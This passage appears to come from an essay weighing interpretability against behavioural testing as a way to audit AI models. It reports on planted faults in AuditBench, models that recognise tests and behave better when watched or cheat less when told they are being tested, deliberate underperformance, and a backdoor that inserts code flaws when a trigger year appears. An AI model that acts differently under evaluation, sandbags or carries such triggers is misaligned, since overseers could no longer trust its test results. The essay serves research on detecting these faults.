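One planted behaviour was a bias against AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The table gives the results for one model with this behaviour.

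| What the investigator had besides conversation | Successful attempts out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| A sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| A model trained to describe internal activity in words | 14 |
| Either of two tools that generated varied inputs | 15 |

A paper that reported only the first two rows could present the sparse autoencoder as a success. The last row shows that the investigator didn't need it. Any claim that interpretability finds what tests miss therefore needs a comparison with a good outside method, just as claims about features need comparisons with random networks.

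Sheshadri and colleagues also looked at why useful evidence sometimes didn't help. In one case, the sparse autoencoder surfaced features for the format of programming-contest problems, which pointed towards the planted behaviour of faking solutions to coding problems. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. In other cases, a noisy tool led the investigator to pursue faults the model didn't have. These results partly depend on the ability of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, because a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence.

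The planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to natural ones. Researchers created them with narrow extra training, which can leave unusually clear traces inside a network, so internal tools might do even worse on faults that arise naturally. However, *AuditBench* cites a 2025 exercise in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

The outside methods that did well involved much more than scoring a model on a test. An investigator who can talk to a model, follow up on a strange answer and try hundreds of inputs may find faults that no fixed set of questions covers. The evidence supports Lipton's view that people need more than a score, but better questioning can provide some of what they need.

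### Models that recognise a test

A fixed test is also less useful if the model can recognise it. Before releasing a model, developers put it in simulated situations where it could do something harmful. Good behaviour in the simulation is useful evidence only if the model would behave similarly in a real situation. A model that can tell the two apart may behave differently in each, and developers could then learn little from the test about the harm it would do once deployed.

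Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with the model in 2025, describes an attempt to check whether the model's good behavior depended on recognizing that it was being tested. In one set of 100 simulated situations, the model took no harmful actions, but in over 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Researchers had found internal features related to fakeness and fiction that became more active on such tests as training went on. They suppressed these and similar patterns, one at a time, and ran the situations again.

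Suppressing some patterns raised the rate of harmful actions from zero to as much as 8% or 9%, though most raised it to between 1% and 5% or had no effect. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features with the same force produced no harmful actions, so the rise probably didn't come from disturbing the network in general. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a rate of about 11% without any suppression. In another set of tests, about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero throughout.

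Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, and that the model had also improved in unrelated ways. The conclusion is reasonable, but a suppressed pattern might represent both recognition of a test and a tendency to behave well, in which case suppressing it would worsen behaviour by weakening that tendency. The researchers thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. When they did not intervene in the network, the patterns only weakly predicted whether an earlier version of the model would behave well in a given attempt.

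This is some of the best evidence that internal analysis can find what a test score does not show. The model's score was perfect, and the analysis gave a reason to trust it less. However, the model's responses already showed that it often recognised the tests. The analysis helped the researchers estimate how much that recognition affected its behaviour.

Interpretability may matter more when the model doesn't write down its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic describes a test of whether its model would take destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, it found signs that the model recognized the test without mentioning it in its text. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI stopped reporting, and under 1% in conversations with real users who had agreed to the use of their data.

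The contrast between 26% on benchmark problems and 1% in ordinary conversations is more convincing than either number alone, because a tool that reported suspicions at random would report them in ordinary conversations too. But benchmark problems and ordinary conversations also differ in subject and style, and the tool might be responding to those differences even where the model wasn't treating the problem as a test.

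Anthropic regularly includes this kind of analysis in its reports, such as its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated investigator with interpretability tools examined records of simulated situations. In 43% of them, a judging model found that Claude Mythos 5.2's recognition of a test was connected to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

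Those percentages come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, which objects that the report hardly estimates how the recognition affects the model's behavior. The 43% doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse in those cases, or by how much, so readers can't use it to calculate how far to discount the model's good test results.

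A simple experiment can measure such an effect directly, without looking inside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the same forum, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they sometimes cheated, with and without a statement that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The statement reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts, and the older Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it covers a single task. The experiment also can't show what a model does when it recognises a test without being told, which is where internal analysis would be most useful.

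### When the mechanism matters

In a November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez and colleagues recommend it as a complement to behavioural tests, which they describe as fast, cheap and essential for deciding what deserves closer study. Knowing the mechanism helps when two models give the same outputs for different reasons, since one may rely on a shortcut that will fail on new data. It can also help when a model's outputs conceal what it is doing, or when someone wants a guarantee covering untested inputs.

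Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and to insert flaws when it gave another. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. In later work, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity could predict whether the trigger was present, with an AUC above 0.99. A test that never included the second year would have missed the fault. However, the researchers had planted the fault and knew what to look for, and the classifiers detected it but didn't remove it.

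Barez and colleagues also list false confidence among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, because an explanation can be correct but incomplete. On the pneumonia card, an inspector might trace the 2 points for age and the 3 for low blood pressure, change each input and confirm that the total moves as expected. Her findings would be true, but she would have missed the minus 2 for asthma. She might then trust the card more than a colleague who had never looked at it would.

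This mistake is much easier to make in a large network, because nobody can see how many parts remain. Researchers may find one pathway that affects a behaviour without knowing whether others produce it too. Knowing where a computation happens doesn't guarantee control over it, because blocking one part may leave the behaviour largely unchanged.

This weakens one of the survey's own arguments. Barez and colleagues say that verifying that a model lacks a capability requires mechanistic analysis, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They are logically right about the tests, but an incomplete account of the mechanism can't verify an absence any better, since the capability may be in the unexplained part. The inspector has to read every weight on the card to be sure that it never lowers the score for asthma, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for a language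 model.

Barez and colleagues write that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanism makes the model safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. Earlier experiments give some reason for caution, since people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its large errors in predicting apartment prices.

### Whether explanations change what people do

A correct explanation prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that people often generate explanations and then discard them without doing anything differently. About 76% of the research papers they analysed demonstrated or discussed some practical benefit. Most of the practitioners they surveyed said that explanations had helped them, but 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their work.

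A few explanations have led developers to act. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic says its natural language autoencoders helped researchers find the training data that caused this. The fault was already obvious from the outputs, and a test score would have been of little use because it can show that something is wrong without showing what to fix.

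Such stories come mostly from the companies that build the tools, and they rarely include a comparison. Nobody knows how long Anthropic's researchers would have taken to find the same data by searching for it directly. A fair experiment would give two groups of engineers similar faults, provide explanations to only one group, and record how many faults each group fixed and how long it took. This would be an application-grounded evaluation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense.

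### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether experiments like that are the right way to judge interpretability. Pragmatic researchers want methods that help with practical tasks now, such as monitoring a model or changing its behaviour, even if nobody fully understands why the methods work. Ambitious researchers want a complete causal account of a model's computation, even if it takes great effort. Barez and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nanda and others for the pragmatic position and by Gao for the ambitious one. Nanda was also the first author of the study of the network that adds on a clock face, one of the most complete accounts of a network so far.

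Both groups call their aim interpretability, but in effect they define it differently. A pragmatic researcher considers a model more interpretable if studying it has helped somebody do a chosen task better, such as finding a planted fault. This is close to the definition of Kim and colleagues, who asked whether a user could predict a method's results, but it allows useful tasks other than prediction. An ambitious researcher considers a model interpretable only if a person knows how it gets from input to output, with little left unexplained. This is stricter than the definition of Gambhir and colleagues, who also ask for an understanding of a model's inner workings but accept an approximate one.

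The two definitions lead to different verdicts on the same work. The clock-face study succeeds by the ambitious standard, but a neural network that adds numbers has little practical use. A pragmatic researcher would value the study mainly for revealing progress in training that the test loss didn't show. The classifiers that detect the trigger for flawed code succeed by the pragmatic standard instead, because they do a useful job extremely well but explain almost nothing about how the network produces the flaws.

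The strongest argument for the pragmatic approach is that it gives researchers feedback. Someone who has to find a planted fault soon learns whether the method works. A researcher who seeks understanding for its own sake can be satisfied by a false explanation, as the work on random networks showed. Complete explanations are also slow to produce. Explaining the clock-face network took several teams more than three years, and developers replace their language models far more often than that.

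Ambitious researchers can answer that somebody has already thought of every planted fault. The incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim described applies to these tasks as much as to any other test, and a method that finds 14 known behaviours may miss a fifteenth that nobody imagined. Feedback can also come from sources other than practical success. Compact proofs, for example, measure how much of a small network's accuracy an explanation can guarantee, without anyone choosing a fault to look for.

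The strength of this answer depends on whether a partial account is useful. If it is, ambitious research should eventually produce tools that beat good outside methods, and pragmatic researchers would have reason to adopt them. If a useful guarantee requires understanding nearly the whole mechanism, many years of progress might bring no practical benefit, and researchers couldn't use experiments on planted faults to tell slow progress from failure.

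The pragmatic definition judges a method only by its success at the task, and by that standard the best method in *AuditBench* is a program that sends a model many varied inputs and never examines its internal activity. A pragmatic researcher should therefore recommend that program, whether or not anyone would call it interpretability. An ambitious researcher could accept all the study's results and still object that nobody learned how the models worked by using the program.
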